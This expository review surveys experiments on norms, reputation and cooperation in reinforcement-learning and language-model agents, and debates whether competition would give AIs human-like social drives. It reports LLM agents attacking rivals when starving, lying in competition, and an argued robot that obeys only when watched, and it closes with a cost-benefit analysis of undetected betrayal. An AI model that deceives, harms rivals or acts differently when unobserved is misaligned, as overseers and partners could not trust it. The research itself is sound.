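These agents have a built-in social drive to punish what the group punishes, much like the conformist punishment that Henrich and Boyd proposed. But they get no reward for the group's good opinion, so w in the approval formula is still zero. They obey because a zap freezes them for 25 steps, and a second one soon afterwards takes 10 points and removes them for another 25.

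Vinitsky and colleagues also tested which parts of the design mattered, using a version of Cleanup in which agents must agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clear. Agents that learned only from the zaps they saw themselves did better than agents without classifiers, but worse than those with the full public record. In the main experiments, the researchers stopped the classifiers from learning after 50 million steps. When they let the classifiers keep learning, the group's earnings rose sharply and then fell.

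The researchers are not sure why. Agents may have kept zapping hard workers by accident, which would train the classifiers to recommend it. Or the norm may have worked too well. Once nobody shirks, a classifier gets no new examples of punished shirking and may stop classifying it as something the group disapproves of, which would allow shirking to return.

### Paying for dirty jobs

Groups can also reward behaviour they want. *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2022) simulates a settlement whose members repeatedly choose to hunt, forage, clean or stand guard. Hunting earns the most, 6 points, but only if enough neighbours hunt too. Cleaning and guarding earn nothing, but without them waste and raids can wipe out everyone else's earnings. Selfish learners all became foragers, because at least five neighbours would have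 had to try hunting at the same moment to discover its benefit.

A norm in this model is a table that sets how much a member in one role gives to, or takes from, a neighbour in another. Under one norm that emerged, hunters take 1.45 points from each neighbouring forager and give 0.60 to each neighbouring cleaner. A cleaner surrounded by eight hunters gets 8 × 0.60 = 4.80, and a hunter with one cleaner nearby keeps 5.40. If the cleaner took up hunting and nobody replaced it, waste would build up until hunting earned nothing.

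A program found these norms by trial and error, starting with random rules. It changed some of the rules, let the group relearn its roles, and kept the change if the average payoff rose by more than a small penalty for each extra rule. Groups with the resulting norms did better than selfish groups without them. They also did better than groups whose members were rewarded for their neighbours' payoffs, so compensating selfish agents worked better here than making them value their neighbours' payoffs.

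The method was less reliable in a second game, where herders share a pasture that can be grazed bare. In two of its five environments, only 4 and 7 of the 30 runs produced norms that kept the grass growing.

Members of these groups cannot refuse to pay or punish because the program carries out every transfer, which removes the problem of who bears the burden of enforcement. The program also selects norms by how much they raise the group's payoff, as Wang and colleagues did with shared reward networks. The content of the rules and the division of labour they produced did emerge.

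### A built-in concern for reputation

McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, put a concern for reputation directly into the reward function of agents playing Cleanup. With their average settings, the reward is

reward = points − 2.7 × shortfall − 0.18 × excess

The shortfall is how far an agent's recent cleaning is below the group's average, and the excess is how far it is above. If the average is 10 units, an agent that has cleaned 6 loses 10.8, while one that has cleaned 14 loses 0.72.

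This lopsided penalty can get cleaning started. Suppose one of five agents happens to clean 10 units while the rest clean none, so the average is 2. The cleaner loses 1.44 and each of the others loses 5.4, which gives them a strong reason to clean more. But if no agent cleans, there is no penalty.

McKee and colleagues trained 120 agents in an identifiable condition, where each agent received everyone's cleaning record, and another 120 in an anonymous condition, where each received records only from agents nearby. They also had 120 people play similar versions of the game for money in groups of five. When all five players did a fair amount of cleaning, each collected 372 apples on average, compared with 110 when none did. A player who shirked while the other four cleaned collected 466, which gave players a reason to shirk.

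Both agents and people cleaned more and earned more when they were identifiable. They also became less likely to divide the river into territories and more likely to take turns cleaning it. The agents had a built-in concern for reputation but no built-in tendency to take turns, so the match with human behaviour is impressive.

This is weaker evidence that the people wanted approval. Identifying players also makes it easier to see whose turn it is and to fine the right person. Players could give up 4 points to take 40 from someone else, so a selfish player might clean more in the identifiable game just to avoid these fines.

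The agents' concern for reputation is also narrower than a drive for approval. A formula compares their cleaning with the average, and the other agents don't form or express opinions. The formula can only subtract points, so an agent can avoid something like shame but can't earn anything like praise.

### What the designers supplied

| Experiment | Supplied by the designers | Emerged |
|---|---|---|
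| Köster and colleagues | Taboos, visible offenders, a reward for punishing them | Skill at punishing, then obedience |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | A public record of punishment, a bonus for punishing with the group | Which behaviour the group punishes |
| Yaman and colleagues | Compulsory payments and fines, selection for group payoff | Who pays whom, and who does which job |
| McKee and colleagues | Cleaning records, a penalty for cleaning less than average | More cleaning, turn-taking |

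More recent work tries to leave more of this to the agents. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026) aims to guide agents towards learning when punishment is useful. It criticises earlier designs for simply adding a punishing action, relying on reputation systems or assuming that punishing is rewarding. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents built on language models share a renewable resource. They propose norms in ordinary language, vote on them and copy members who do well. Nobody tells them how their payoffs work, so they have to infer the effects of overuse from experience.

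*The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) uses the idea of a correlated equilibrium to connect experiments like those of Köster and Vinitsky with evolutionary game theory. Traffic lights are the usual example of such an equilibrium. Drivers base their choices on a shared signal, and none of them gains by ignoring it as long as the others follow it. A norm can work in the same way, which helps explain how a group can get stuck on blue berries.

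Other designers have kept control of the rules and made punishment more severe. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), language-model agents compete for a limited total reward, and their prompts specify which norms to follow. The agents can report one another, and in the simplest version the system removes every reported agent, which then earns nothing more. This is close to survival competition, and it gives agents a strong reason to avoid offending their peers. But each agent also gains when a rival is removed, so removing every reported agent rewards false accusations. The paper also explores more robust mechanisms.

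### Removing the punishers

If agents obey only because of punishment, they should stop when the punishers leave. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* proposes a measure based on this idea, in which a person's motivation counts as more intrinsic the less their compliance depends on outside rewards.

Köster and colleagues carried out part of this test. They copied agents at different stages of training, switched off their learning, and put each one alone in an empty room with a single berry for up to 30 steps. Agents trained under the taboos avoided the forbidden berries, including the harmless one, even though nobody was there to punish them. So they were not working out the chance of punishment each time, as the calculating agent in the food-sharing example would. But with their learning switched off, the agents could not discover that the punishers had gone, so we cannot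 tell from this test how long they would have kept obeying.

Suppose we leave the learning on. A harmless taboo berry is worth 4 points, and while the punishers were around, eating one led to a 35-point loss 40% of the time. The agent has learned to value eating it at 4 − 0.4 × 35 = −10, and values walking past at 0. Now the punishers leave. If each berry closes a tenth of the gap, as each gift did in the food-sharing example, the value after n berries is

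4 − 14 × 0.9^n

This rises above zero at the twelfth berry. But the agent can learn from the berries only by eating them, and it avoids them. If it never tries one, it will keep obeying. If it tries one by chance in 1% of encounters, it will need about 1,200 encounters to change its behaviour, or about 12,500 encounters (125 berries) if it learns a tenth as fast.

The trained agent in the food-sharing example stopped sharing after seven unreturned gifts, because it learned from each one that sharing no longer benefited it. Obedience learned from punishment can last far longer, because an agent that avoids the forbidden act doesn't find out that the act is now safe. An agent that keeps obeying for thousands of encounters may therefore have only a habit that it rarely tests.

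A better test would make the agent break the rule. Researchers could put it in a room where the taboo berry is the only food, let it eat 50 without punishment, and then offer it a choice again. By then, the agent in the example values the berry at 3.9 and will eat it freely. An agent whose reward function itself deducts 5 points for breaking the taboo still gets 4 − 5 = −1 from every berry, so it goes back to avoiding them once it has a choice. No amount of safe experience will remove this obedience, because it comes from what the agent finds rewarding.

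To look for an approval drive, researchers could keep the punishers but make their beam harmless, so that a zap conveys only disapproval. Agents would probably avoid it at first, because zaps used to mean losing points. A learned dislike should fade after enough harmless zaps. If a zap follows every taboo berry and counts as one unit of disapproval, only an agent whose weight on approval, w, is above 4 would keep refusing the berry's 4 points.

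Köster's agents have a w of zero, so with enough further training they should lose the silly taboo. They would probably lose the useful one as well, since agents without rules never learned to avoid the poison. McKee's agents should behave differently from Köster's if researchers abolished the fines. They would still lose reward for cleaning less than average, so they would have a reason to keep up with their group as long as they could see what the others did. No amount of retraining would remove that motive, because McKee and colleagues wrote it into the reward function.

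## What do language-model agents do when they compete to survive?

The agents in the last section started out untrained, so any obedience they showed must have come from the games they played. Agents built on language models, however, already have social habits when a researcher puts them into a survival game. A language model is a program that has learned to continue text, most of it written by people, and that text contains many examples of people sharing, flattering, taking revenge and pleading for their lives. Developers then usually train the model further on human ratings of its answers, which teaches it to please people.

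In most survival experiments with these agents, the model itself never changes. A program sends it a text prompt describing the situation and carries out the action it chooses. The agent can learn only from information in later prompts. No reward function operates during play, so there is no weight on approval (w) for competition to raise. If an agent helps a rival, it may be following an instruction in the prompt, or the model may have had the habit before the experiment began. We have to rule out both explanations before attributing the help to competition.

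### Habits from human text

In 2025, Zhu and colleagues adapted Asch's conformity experiment to language models. They took questions that a model answered correctly on its own and showed it the same wrong answer from several imaginary participants before each one. The models often switched to that answer. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, point out that these participants were only lines of text and could not react to the model. It therefore risked nothing by disagreeing, unlike Asch's participants, who sat in a room with people who might laugh at them. Anagnou and Salge conclude that the model was reproducing a habit that real social pressure had maintained in the people who wrote its training text.

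Training to follow instructions reduced this conformity sharply in two families of models and slightly in two others that had conformed little to begin with. The conformity therefore seems to come more from human text than from instruction training.

People conform either to be right or to be accepted. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, separated the two by having models vote on a question with no correct answer: whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. They told each model that it privately preferred one fruit and that its colleagues preferred the other. Four of the six models switched to their colleagues' choice more often when told that everyone would see their names next to their votes, and five did when also told that the vote would affect how others evaluated them. GPT-5.1 hardly responded to a public vote but responded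 strongly to being evaluated.

An agent that wanted approval would behave this way, and so would a calculating agent that wanted a good evaluation or a model that simply predicted what an office worker would do.

Newer models conform too, within limits. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, asked six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to fill in blanks in sentences, such as one about a surgeon who stays ____ despite the chaos in the emergency room. They asked each question 100 times to measure how often a model chose each word, then asked again after telling the model that other participants had all chosen a word it had chosen less often.

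If the word was one the model sometimes wrote unprompted, its share rose by 22 percentage points with one other participant and by 49 with ten. If the model had never written the word but it was close in meaning to the model's favourite, its share rose by 30 points with ten others. The share did not rise for words with a very different meaning. Asch's participants often accepted an obviously wrong answer, whereas these models moved towards the group's answer only when it was already plausible to them. That looks more like using others' opinions as information than like wanting to fit in.

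### Paying when there is nothing to gain

Language models also bring habits of generosity. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in 3,950 games about preventing a disaster. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund reaches 120 units, the players keep what they have left. Otherwise, they lose it all with probability p.

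If all six pay an equal share of 20, each keeps 20. If nobody pays, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average, which is 36 when p is 0.1 and 4 when p is 0.9. So paying is better for the group only when p is above one half. In an earlier experiment where people played by these rules, half the groups succeeded when p was 0.9 and none did when it was 0.1.

Four of the five models paid about 20 units at every level of risk above zero. Four also paid when the risk was zero, although this helped nobody and reduced their own savings. The researchers removed moral and descriptive wording such as "disaster" from the prompt, and in a further version also said that only the player's own final cash payoff mattered.

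| Model | Units paid at zero risk | With neutral wording | Told that only own cash matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

Neither sympathy nor competition can explain why the models contributed at zero risk, because nobody benefits from those contributions and the models had not been selected for playing the game well. Huynh and colleagues call this behaviour a default, and suggest that an equal split may be the obvious answer or that developers' training encourages models to contribute their share. Several models correctly identified which choice earned more at each level of risk, but kept contributing the same amount. If the experiment had tested them only at high risk, their behaviour would have looked like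 sensible cooperation.

### Agents that can starve

In the best-known survival experiment, *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025), language-model agents lived on a 30-by-30 grid with scattered sources of energy. Moving took 2 units of energy, staying still took 1, and reproducing took 150. An agent that ran out died. Agents could give energy to others nearby, or kill them and take theirs. The prompt contained these rules but no goal.

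When energy was plentiful, agents reproduced and shared without being told to. GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally, while GPT-4.1 mini agents often tried to reproduce and shared very little.

Masumori and Ikegami then placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no other source. Each could live for about 20 steps by staying still, or roughly double that by killing the other. In a separate test, they told an agent to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. The path was sometimes safe and sometimes crossed poison, in which case the prompt included a warning that the poison would soon kill the agent.

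| Model | Attacked when starving | Shared when starving | Obeyed, safe path | Obeyed, lethal path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
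| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

Masumori and Ikegami report attack rates of over 80% in the strongest models, but only GPT-4o reached that level. The percentages correspond to six trials per model, so GPT-4o attacked in five. Five of the eight models never attacked, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that larger models are more aggressive. The reported fall in obedience from 100% to 33% also comes from only three models. Three of the larger models obeyed every time, walking into the poison.

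If these agents had a general drive to survive, we would expect the same models to attack when starving and to refuse instructions to cross lethal poison. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials but always obeyed the instruction to cross. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused to cross, but gave its energy away when it was starving.

GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials, but in only one of six when the prompt included the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game". Masumori and Ikegami suggest that its aggression may therefore reflect a genuine survival instinct. But with so few trials, a difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The added sentence may also have changed the kind of story the model was continuing. The prompt asked agents for their "thoughts and feelings", which encourages a model to play a character, and starving characters in stories often fight.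 Anagnou and Salge similarly suggest that the models avoid death because it has bad associations in their training text.

### Whose energy counts?

Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026), in *The Energy Society*, tied survival to the amount of text an agent produces. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each time an agent in this society thinks or speaks, it loses

energy = 0.015 × tokens × √(model size)

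Five small open models ran together for 30 rounds, in five runs for each version of the experiment. A model of size 4 that writes 4,000 tokens loses 120 units of energy, and one of size 9 loses 180. Agents gain 200, 500 or 800 units by correctly answering easy, medium or hard exam questions, and agents that answer the same question correctly split the reward. An agent with no energy stops until another donates some.

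In one version, the prompt told agents to maximise their own energy, and in the other it told them to maximise the total energy of all agents. Under the individual goal, no agent donated. The three smaller models survived every run, while the two larger ones ran out of energy after an average of 14 and 5 rounds. Under the shared goal, 29% of the actions of one smaller model, Gemma4-E4B, were donations, and the agents gave almost all donations to the two larger models. The larger models then lasted an average of 19 and 10 rounds, but Gemma4-E4B ran out of energy in two of the five runs.

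The donations didn't make the society more productive. The three smaller models earned more energy from jobs than they spent under the individual goal, but none of the five did under the shared goal, partly because the donors kept reviving models that wasted energy. When Hansen and colleagues made all models use the same amount of energy per token, no model ran out of energy or donated any under either goal.

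The agents rarely chose to harm one another. When the researchers let them ruin a job for 10 units of energy, only one model did so, four times in total and only under the individual goal. But agents pursuing their own energy more often recommended the same job to several others while avoiding it themselves, which would have made the others split the reward.

Language models can also be dishonest in competition without being told to. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which agents build industry and armies, draw on a shared natural environment and announce whom they will attack next. Some of them deceived others even when the prompt did not permit lying. Language models can lie from the first round because people have written so much about lying, whereas the robots that Floreano and colleagues evolved needed many generations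 to start using their lights to lure others.

Selection could not have produced a new motive in any of these worlds. The Energy Society had no newborns. In the grid world, every newborn was a copy of the same model with the same instructions, so the families that grew had no heritable differences from those that died out.

### Ten generations of donors

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) added inheritance. Twelve agents start with 10 units each and meet in random pairs that never repeat. In each pair, the donor gives up as many units as it likes, and the recipient gets double that amount. The donor sees how generous the recipient was in its last turn as donor, and how generous the agent it gave to had been before that, so reputation can sustain giving.

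After 12 rounds, the richer half survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, and each writes its own one-sentence strategy. This continues for ten generations. The researchers ran the game five times with each of three models.

Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous on average. The opening gift was 40% of an agent's resources in a typical first-generation strategy and 62% in a typical tenth-generation one. GPT-4o societies became less generous in all five runs, and the opening gift in their sample strategies fell from 20% to 6%. Gemini 1.5 Flash societies varied, and several improved before collapsing.

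Even Claude societies failed in two of five runs. In those two, agents gave away an average of 44% and 47% in the first generation, compared with 50% to 54% in the three that succeeded. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society needs a certain amount of generosity at the start to avoid becoming selfish.

The researchers then let agents spend some of their own resources to reduce another's. The option helped the Claude societies, which used it in 0.06% of encounters, and hurt the Gemini societies, which used it in 14%.

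It is unclear how much of the change selection caused. In the best Claude run, new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and in the best GPT-4o run they were often less generous. If a model tends to make any strategy it rewrites a little more generous, its society will become more generous even if generosity does not affect survival. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

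Cooperation depends on the game as well as the model. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* describes 50 GPT-4o agents that played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours in a network while their prompts evolved over 100 generations. Cooperation persisted, although societies of GPT-4o agents had become steadily less generous in the donor game. In theory, repeated meetings and fixed neighbours both favour cooperation, and the donor game had neither.

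### Newer models and larger populations

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked models to write complete strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude, and then let the attitudes compete. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated this with the newer models GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each population had 12 agents, and attitudes that earned more left more copies until every agent had the same attitude.

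Aggressive strategies took over in only 2% to 27% of runs, depending on the model and the wording of the prompt. If attitude made no difference, each of the three attitudes would take over in a third of runs when all were equally common at the start. With the standard prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies earned about 1.1 points per round against its cooperative ones, which retaliated, while cooperative strategies earned 3 against each other.

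This advantage is fragile. When eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive and random errors reversed a tenth of all moves, aggression took over in 52% to 77% of runs, close to the 67% expected by chance. Zúñiga Bolívar also notes that in a later study by Willis and colleagues, with hundreds of agents, newer models made outcomes worse for society.

These matches lasted 1,000 rounds, so even a population of simple tit-for-tat programs would have kept out defectors. The experiment shows that current models can write good reciprocal strategies, but not that selection made any agent care about others, because the researchers assigned the attitudes and selection only changed how common they were.

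Selection can favour opposite behaviour in the same game, depending on who competes with whom. Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs from their disaster game to calculate which of the five models would spread if agents imitated those that earned more. In a population of six, all playing at one table, Qwen3-235B won, and it usually stopped paying in the last round. A player who pays less than the others at a table always ends up with more than they do, even if the table misses its target. When the risk of disaster was 90%, populations under this selection reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% when models were chosen at random.

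In a population of 30, agents also compete with those at other tables, so causing its own table to fail hurts an agent more. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributes exactly its share, won in this larger population when the risk was 50% or 90%. Huynh and colleagues also cite a study in which prompts evolved to be selfish under individual selection but stayed helpful under selection between groups. Wang and colleagues' agents likewise learned to cooperate in Cleanup only when they were selected on the group's score or carefully matched with partners.

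### A market with a neutral control

Measuring the effect of selection requires a comparison population that reproduces in the same way but gives successful agents no advantage. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) includes one. Twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, answer one arithmetic question per round for 25 rounds. They differ only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each question.

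Every agent starts with 1,000 units of money and earns 100 per answer. In one market, each wrong answer brings a fine of 500, so an agent must be right at least 80% of the time to avoid losing money. In the other, wrong answers carry no fine, but each token the agent writes costs 1 unit. An agent that writes 309 tokens per answer, the average at the start, goes bankrupt in the fifth round.

The program replaces each bankrupt agent with a new one. It picks a parent from the five most profitable agents and prompts the model to rewrite the parent's system prompt "with variation". The neutral population has no money. Each round, the program replaces two randomly chosen agents with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents.

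| Population | Correct answers, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The neutral population's improvement was not statistically significant over ten runs, so it could be due to chance. But if it is real, rewriting alone accounted for about half of the improvement in the first market. Without the neutral population, the researchers would have credited all of that improvement to selection. The second market gives clearer evidence of selection, because its agents became less accurate even though rewriting seemed to make agents more accurate.

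Nobody told the agents about fines, charges or bankruptcy, and they had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not have planned this. Selection spread instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" because agents that wrote less stayed in business. The market did not reward wrong answers, but these agents gave them because the model needs to write out its working to get hard sums right. A social motive could spread in the same way, as a side effect of another trait that helps agents survive. This market could not have shown that, because the agents never met.

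The same control would show whether selection made Claude's societies more generous in the donor game. Researchers would choose the six survivors at random and hide the scores from newcomers, since the original prompt tells newcomers the advice comes from the best performers. If generosity rose just as fast, the model's own leanings would explain the rise.

### Who decides what is at stake?

Anagnou and Salge argue that most experiments of this kind cannot reveal what language models care about, because the experimenter has already decided it. Vallinder and Hughes told their agents to maximise their resources. In another experiment, 24 agents met in pairs and each chose a name from a list, gaining 100 points if the two names matched and losing 50 if they didn't. The group settled on one name, but models of convention predict this for any agents that try to win points. Researchers also set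 the payoffs in laboratory experiments on humans, but we know much more about what people want outside the laboratory.

The criticism applies more to stated goals than to payoffs. Whether agents in the Energy Society donated at all depended on a single sentence about whose energy to maximise. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o moved in opposite directions under the same payoffs in the donor game, and most of Huynh and colleagues' models did not respond to a large change in payoffs. The models' training better explains these results. Neither a goal in the prompt nor a habit from training is a motive that arose through competition.

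Anagnou and Salge propose two comparisons that would help trace a social habit to its source. One is between prompts that state a payoff and prompts that let the model decide what matters. The other is between models before and after the training that follows their initial training on human text. They also warn that an agent may apologise and promise to do better without changing what it does, so researchers should measure its actions.

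### Testing for a motive of their own

| Experiment | What decides who persists | What newcomers inherit | What agents are told | Comparison without selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masumori and Ikegami | Energy | Nothing that varies | The rules | None |
| Hansen and colleagues | Energy | No newcomers | The rules and a goal | None |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Resources | Survivors' advice | The rules and a goal | None |
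| Zúñiga Bolívar | Payoff | An attitude | The rules and an attitude | Calculated odds |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Money | A rewritten prompt | Only the task | Random replacement |

Competition could produce a new motive only if agents inherited something inside the model, such as a reward function that keeps training it or small changes to its network. An evolved prompt would not be enough, because selection would only determine which human habit the model displays. If the sentence "care about what others think" spread through a population, deleting the sentence would remove the behaviour.

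The agents would also need to be able to judge one another. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate (2026)* sets up a donation game in which self-interested agents gossip publicly about partners they will never meet again. But language models are already trained on text about what praise and gossip mean to people, so it would be very hard to tell a drive for approval from an imitation of one.

A signal with no human meaning would avoid this problem. Suppose agents can send each other a triangle or a square. In half of the populations, the first agents send a triangle when they are about to help someone, and in the other half they send a square. Selection acts only on how much food each agent collects, and nobody tells the agents the rules. After many generations, the researchers stop all help and test whether agents will still give up food to receive the signal.

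If agents in the triangle populations kept working for triangles and agents in the square populations kept working for squares, human text could not explain the difference. Neutral populations, in which survival is random, should show no such preference. The researchers would have to keep the agents learning through many unrewarded trials, so that a preference they had only learned would have time to fade.

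A model may slightly prefer one signal from the start, even if the signals are meaningless. Anagnou and Salge describe a follow-up to the naming experiment in which such preferences grew stronger as agents interacted. Above a certain population size, which depended on the model and the words, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. An experiment would therefore have to swap the roles of the triangle and the square between populations, and count the result only if the preference swapped with them.

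## Would agents that plan well still need social drives?

People may want approval for its own sake partly because they can't plan well enough to work out when approval would benefit them. An artificial agent that planned much better might not need such a drive. It could help others whenever doing so benefited it, without ever caring what they thought of it.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in a talk in December 2025 that competition among many AIs might still give them values like ours. Byrnes expects that it won't, and so does Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. For Millidge to be right, competition has to favour cooperation, cooperation has to require social motives, and those motives have to resemble human ones. They would also have to last if some agents became far more powerful than others.

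### Does competition among AIs favour cooperation?

Millidge was answering a worry from the blogger Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch". AIs can copy themselves quickly, so their numbers might grow until resources barely supported them. Any value that did not help an AI spread would then disappear, including any kindness its developers had given it.

Millidge replies that living things have always competed this way, and that this has produced variety. Plankton live in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no super-plankton has displaced all the others. When one species spreads, others gain by evolving to counter it, and no organism has enough energy to be good at everything.

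Humans have values and plankton presumably don't, even though both came out of the same kind of competition. In Millidge's account, people who banded together overpowered those who fought alone, and the bands then needed ways to stop members from cheating. He thinks anger serves this purpose, and that envy helps by keeping anyone from becoming powerful enough to ignore everyone else. Cultures later turned these drives into ideas such as duty and justice. He sees no reason why a society of AIs should not go through something similar.

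Competition does not always produce a drive to do what others want. Kanagawa and Doya's agents, which competed for food without predators, evolved to dislike one another over hundreds of generations. Millidge accepts that cooperative values evolve only under certain conditions, and doubts that AIs would meet all of them.

| Condition | Why human values depend on it | How AIs might differ |
|---|---|---|
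| Roughly equal power | A coalition can restrain any one member | One AI might outmatch the rest |
| Positive-sum dealings | Both sides can gain from a deal | AIs that each pursue a single goal have less to trade |
| A need to deter defection | Many values exist to prevent cheating | AIs might read one another's minds, which would make cheating impossible |
| Memory and reputation | Cheats lose future partners | AIs may remember more and live longer |
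| Communication | Large groups have to coordinate | AIs could share thoughts directly, or even merge |
| Limited computation | Simple rules replace endless calculation | AIs might work out exactly when to defect |

Several of these differences would make AIs more cooperative than people. Millidge expects that AIs able to read one another's minds would create a "hyper-cooperative" world, but that many human values would disappear because nobody needed them any more. He adds that this might be a good thing. Mind-reading could therefore increase cooperative behaviour while removing the motive we associate with it.

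Merging would have a similar effect. Suppose an AI that wants paperclips has 99% of the bargaining power and one that wants staples has 1%. They could merge into one AI that cares 99% about paperclips and 1% about staples. The weaker one would get a permanent share of what it wants without having to please the stronger one. An AI could also avoid dealing with strangers by making copies of itself, which would already share its goals. Millidge suspects that large merged minds would still have to stop some of their parts from reproducing at the expense of the whole, much as a body has to suppress cancer.

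Unequal power is the difference that most clearly threatens cooperation. Millidge points out that even the most powerful AI can be weaker than all the others combined, in which case coalitions can still restrain it.

### Does cooperation require a motive?

Millidge thinks of values as shortcuts. Stealing usually ends badly because other people retaliate, but working this out each time would take too much thought, so people follow the rule "don't steal". An AI with enough computing power would not need the rule. It could keep calculating when to defect, and might never find a good time. Millidge says such AIs could have something like a civilisation, but not values in the sense moral philosophers mean.

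Even an agent that needs shortcuts may not need social drives. A commenter on *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, the forum version of the talk, objects that Millidge conflates two distinctions. The first is whether an agent cares about friendship for its own sake or uses it as a means. The second is whether an agent that uses it as a means works out the benefits each time or follows a rule of thumb it learned earlier. Rules of thumb are easy to drop. A child who learns to ask their parents for lifts stops soon after finding a better way to get around. The commenter thinks that agents who cooperate by rule of thumb would likewise betray their allies once cooperation stopped benefiting them, only a little later than agents who calculate.

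This is the difference between the trained agent and the approval-driven one in the food-sharing example. Limited computation can explain why an agent acts on learned values, but the drives that the reader considers robust came from evolution. Competition can produce those drives only if it acts on the reward functions that agents inherit.

An agent that learned to obey through punishment can keep obeying long after the punishers are gone if it never tests whether disobeying has become safe. Good planning makes this obedience less likely to last, because an agent that understands why it was punished can see the punishers leave and immediately infer that it no longer has to obey.

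Byrnes comes to a similar conclusion in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), where he argues that approval supports human planning. A teenager who hopes to become a doctor in 15 years has to take a chemistry class now. He thinks the teenager usually goes to class because of an immediate pride in being someone who is training to be a doctor. An agent that acts directly on its preferences about the future would take the class without needing to feel proud.

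His prediction depends on how developers build the AI:

- Language models imitate people, so they already behave to some extent as if they wanted approval. Pessimists think this behaviour is fake or will break down as the models become more powerful. Byrnes takes no side, because he doesn't expect language models to lead to artificial general intelligence.
- Agents that get their abilities from reinforcement learning will have no approval drive unless programmers write one into the reward function.
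- Agents that simply maximise a fixed measure of how good the world is have no place for an approval drive that works as it does in people.

Rewarding good behaviour from outside would not be enough. Byrnes expects that if someone secretly pressed a reward button whenever they saw a robot following the rules, the robot would learn to want to be noticed following them and would have no objection to breaking them in private.

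His list leaves out populations like Kanagawa and Doya's prey, where selection over generations, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. In such a population, the case for social drives depends on the weak-planning argument. If agents plan well enough to collect the benefits of approval anyway, selection doesn't favor a higher w, the weight they put on approval.

But Byrnes also gives a reason to think large societies need social motives. He estimates that about 99% of people are intrinsically motivated to follow norms and punish those who break them. This is why a country can find enough honest police officers, judges and tax inspectors to catch the dishonest ones. If nobody had this motive, the rules would have to work even though everyone, including the people enforcing them, was willing to break them, and he thinks no society has ever had rules like that.

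If he is right, groups of AIs with social motives should outcompete groups without them, as Millidge argues. Byrnes allows that very capable AIs might find some other way to make their rules hold, such as merging. The simulations of conscience also suggest that 99% is more than a society needs. In Kido and Takezawa's populations, no more than half of the agents punished, which was enough to keep many selfish agents in line. But unlike capable AIs, those selfish agents could not bribe the punishers or plot against them.

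### A betrayal that might go unnoticed

An example can show when a social drive would be worth having. Suppose an agent gets 100 opportunities to betray a partner. Each betrayal gains it 1, but if others find out, it loses 20 in future dealings. In 80 cases, the chance that others find out is 20%, so betrayal loses 3 on average (1 − 0.2 × 20 = −3). In the other 20 cases, the chance is only 1%, so betrayal gains 0.8 on average.

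An agent that can't tell safe cases from risky ones should never betray anyone, because it would lose an average of 2.24 each time. If it can always tell, it should betray its partner in the 20 safe cases and gain 16 in total. An agent that judges correctly 90% of the time recognises 18 of the safe cases but also mistakes 8 of the risky ones for safe. It gains 14.4 from the safe cases and loses 24 on the risky ones, so it ends up 9.6 worse off than if it had always been honest.

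The agent's partners may also be getting better at detecting betrayal. The table shows the agent's total gain from betraying whenever it thinks betrayal is safe, for different chances of detection in the safest cases. An agent that is always honest gets 0.
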